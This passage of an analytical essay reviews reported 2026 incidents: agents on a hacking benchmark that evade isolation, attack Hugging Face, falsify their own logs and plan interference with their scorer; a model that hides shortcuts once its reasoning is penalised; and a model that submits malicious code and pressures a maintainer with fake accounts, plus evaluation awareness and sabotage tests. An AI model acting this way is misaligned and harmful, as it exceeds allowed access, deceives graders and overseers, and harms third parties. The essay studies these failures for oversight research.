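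Google later made that last mistake by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Someone who read only the chains of thought would have overestimated how much the model had improved. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

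The result is good evidence that training can remove warning signs faster than it removes the behaviour. It isn't evidence that the model foresaw the penalty and decided to keep quiet, because training could have made some sentences less probable without any foresight, as it would for a reflex. The first premise of the argument therefore needs to be qualified, since an agent that learns only from punishment may also learn to fail where nobody looks.

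### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious failures of 2026 were easy to see. In July, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises that require each agent to break into a program through one particular weakness. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into that way, so many agents had an impossible task. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

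OpenAI let three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, examine about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full chains of thought. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. Some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One agent reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

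These agents could reason at length about consequences, yet hundreds of them still failed visibly. This counts against any claim that internal trials already hide most bad behaviour, and it looks much more like Goertzel's stumble than Bostrom's turn. There had also been smaller stumbles earlier. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, two months before the attack.

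However, one detail fits the fourth premise very well. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to produce the correct answer to any exercise. They held back because they expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained it. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had apparently not set up such a check. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scorer. With a more accurate model of it, they could have submitted their answers and passed, and there might have been no attack. People might still have become suspicious when agents solved impossible tasks, but that would have been a much weaker warning.

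The transcripts also contain plans that the agents dropped. One agent had prepared to interfere with the scoring of its own task. It estimated that this would help in fewer than 5 per cent of cases and might spoil its result in more than 20 per cent, so it removed what it had set up. Another considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to private data, but asked the other agents first. It gave up the idea after one of them objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating people to get access).

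The agents rejected the first plan out of self-interest and the second on ethical grounds, but an outside observer would have seen neither a spoiled score nor an email. The investigators could tell the reasons apart only because they had the messages and chains of thought. The ethical objection is also weak evidence about the agents' general tendencies, since they made these decisions during a hacking campaign.

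The record was not completely reliable. At least a fifth of the agents expressed clear interest in altering the logs of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. Every example Wijk and colleagues found was a small, obvious test, but they could not rule out subtler ones. The agents were trying to deceive the scorer and seldom wrote about deceiving people.

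The agents made little effort to disguise their chains of thought, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read those too. The investigators are unsure why. One possible explanation they give is that OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, so the agents may never have learned to expect a grader to see them. If so, this policy, which Google defends, is part of the reason the investigators could reconstruct the incident.

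The investigation also has a weakness. The transcripts were so long that the researchers left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident. It made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) called the attack a warning shot. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, doubts that the next one will be as clear. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she writes that the agents were not trying very hard to be sneaky, and could easily have hidden more if they had focused on human investigators instead of the scorer. Her doubt is a forecast about future agents. The evidence from July shows that agents can work together on concealment for days, but it does not show that they would succeed in hiding their actions from people.

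### An attack the model called harmful

AISI had an incident the same month while testing models' hacking abilities with internet access on and some safety filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept the code. AISI says no harm resulted. Its security team discovered the problem on 28 July from unusual data transfers, not from the model's reasoning.

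In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then repeated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

The model could therefore predict the harm, but its choice did not depend on the prediction, so it did not meet the last condition for an internal trial. A better world model would not have helped, because the model could already make the necessary prediction. The fourth premise also explains this case poorly. If the model had attacked because it mistakenly believed the target was simulated, correcting that belief should have made attacks rarer. AISI (2026) told the model in replays that the target was a real, unrelated person, and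 the attack rate did not fall.

The same finding weakens the case for relying on chains of thought. A monitor that read "these people are simulated" might dismiss the attack as a harmless misunderstanding. Järviniemi and colleagues, who found similar results in models from other companies, warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model writes that it thinks the situation is simulated.

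In four other incidents, Claude models had better grounds for that belief, because their instructions said that they were in a simulation without internet access. An error in the set-up had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic searched its transcripts for more cases and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Searching stored records can reveal failures that nobody noticed at the time, or give some reassurance that there were none.

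### Why newer models failed less often

In AISI's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of the test. This is the problem of the two agents with ten failures each. Either explanation would account for the lower attack rate, and a model that writes that it is being tested may behave differently outside a test.

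AISI had met the same difficulty in the spring, when it tested whether two earlier models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, would sabotage AI safety research. Neither did so spontaneously. AISI called this encouraging but could not rule out that the models had behaved well because they knew they were being evaluated. Mythos Preview did not behave as well in a slightly different test, which measured whether a model would continue sabotage. It did so about twice as often as the older Opus 4.6.

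More capable models do not always have fewer visible failures, either. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models had. According to the fifth premise, an agent will fail visibly less often as its world model improves, provided that it is trying to avoid detection and its tendencies stay the same. GPT-6 Astra failed visibly more often, so at least one of these conditions probably did not hold for it.
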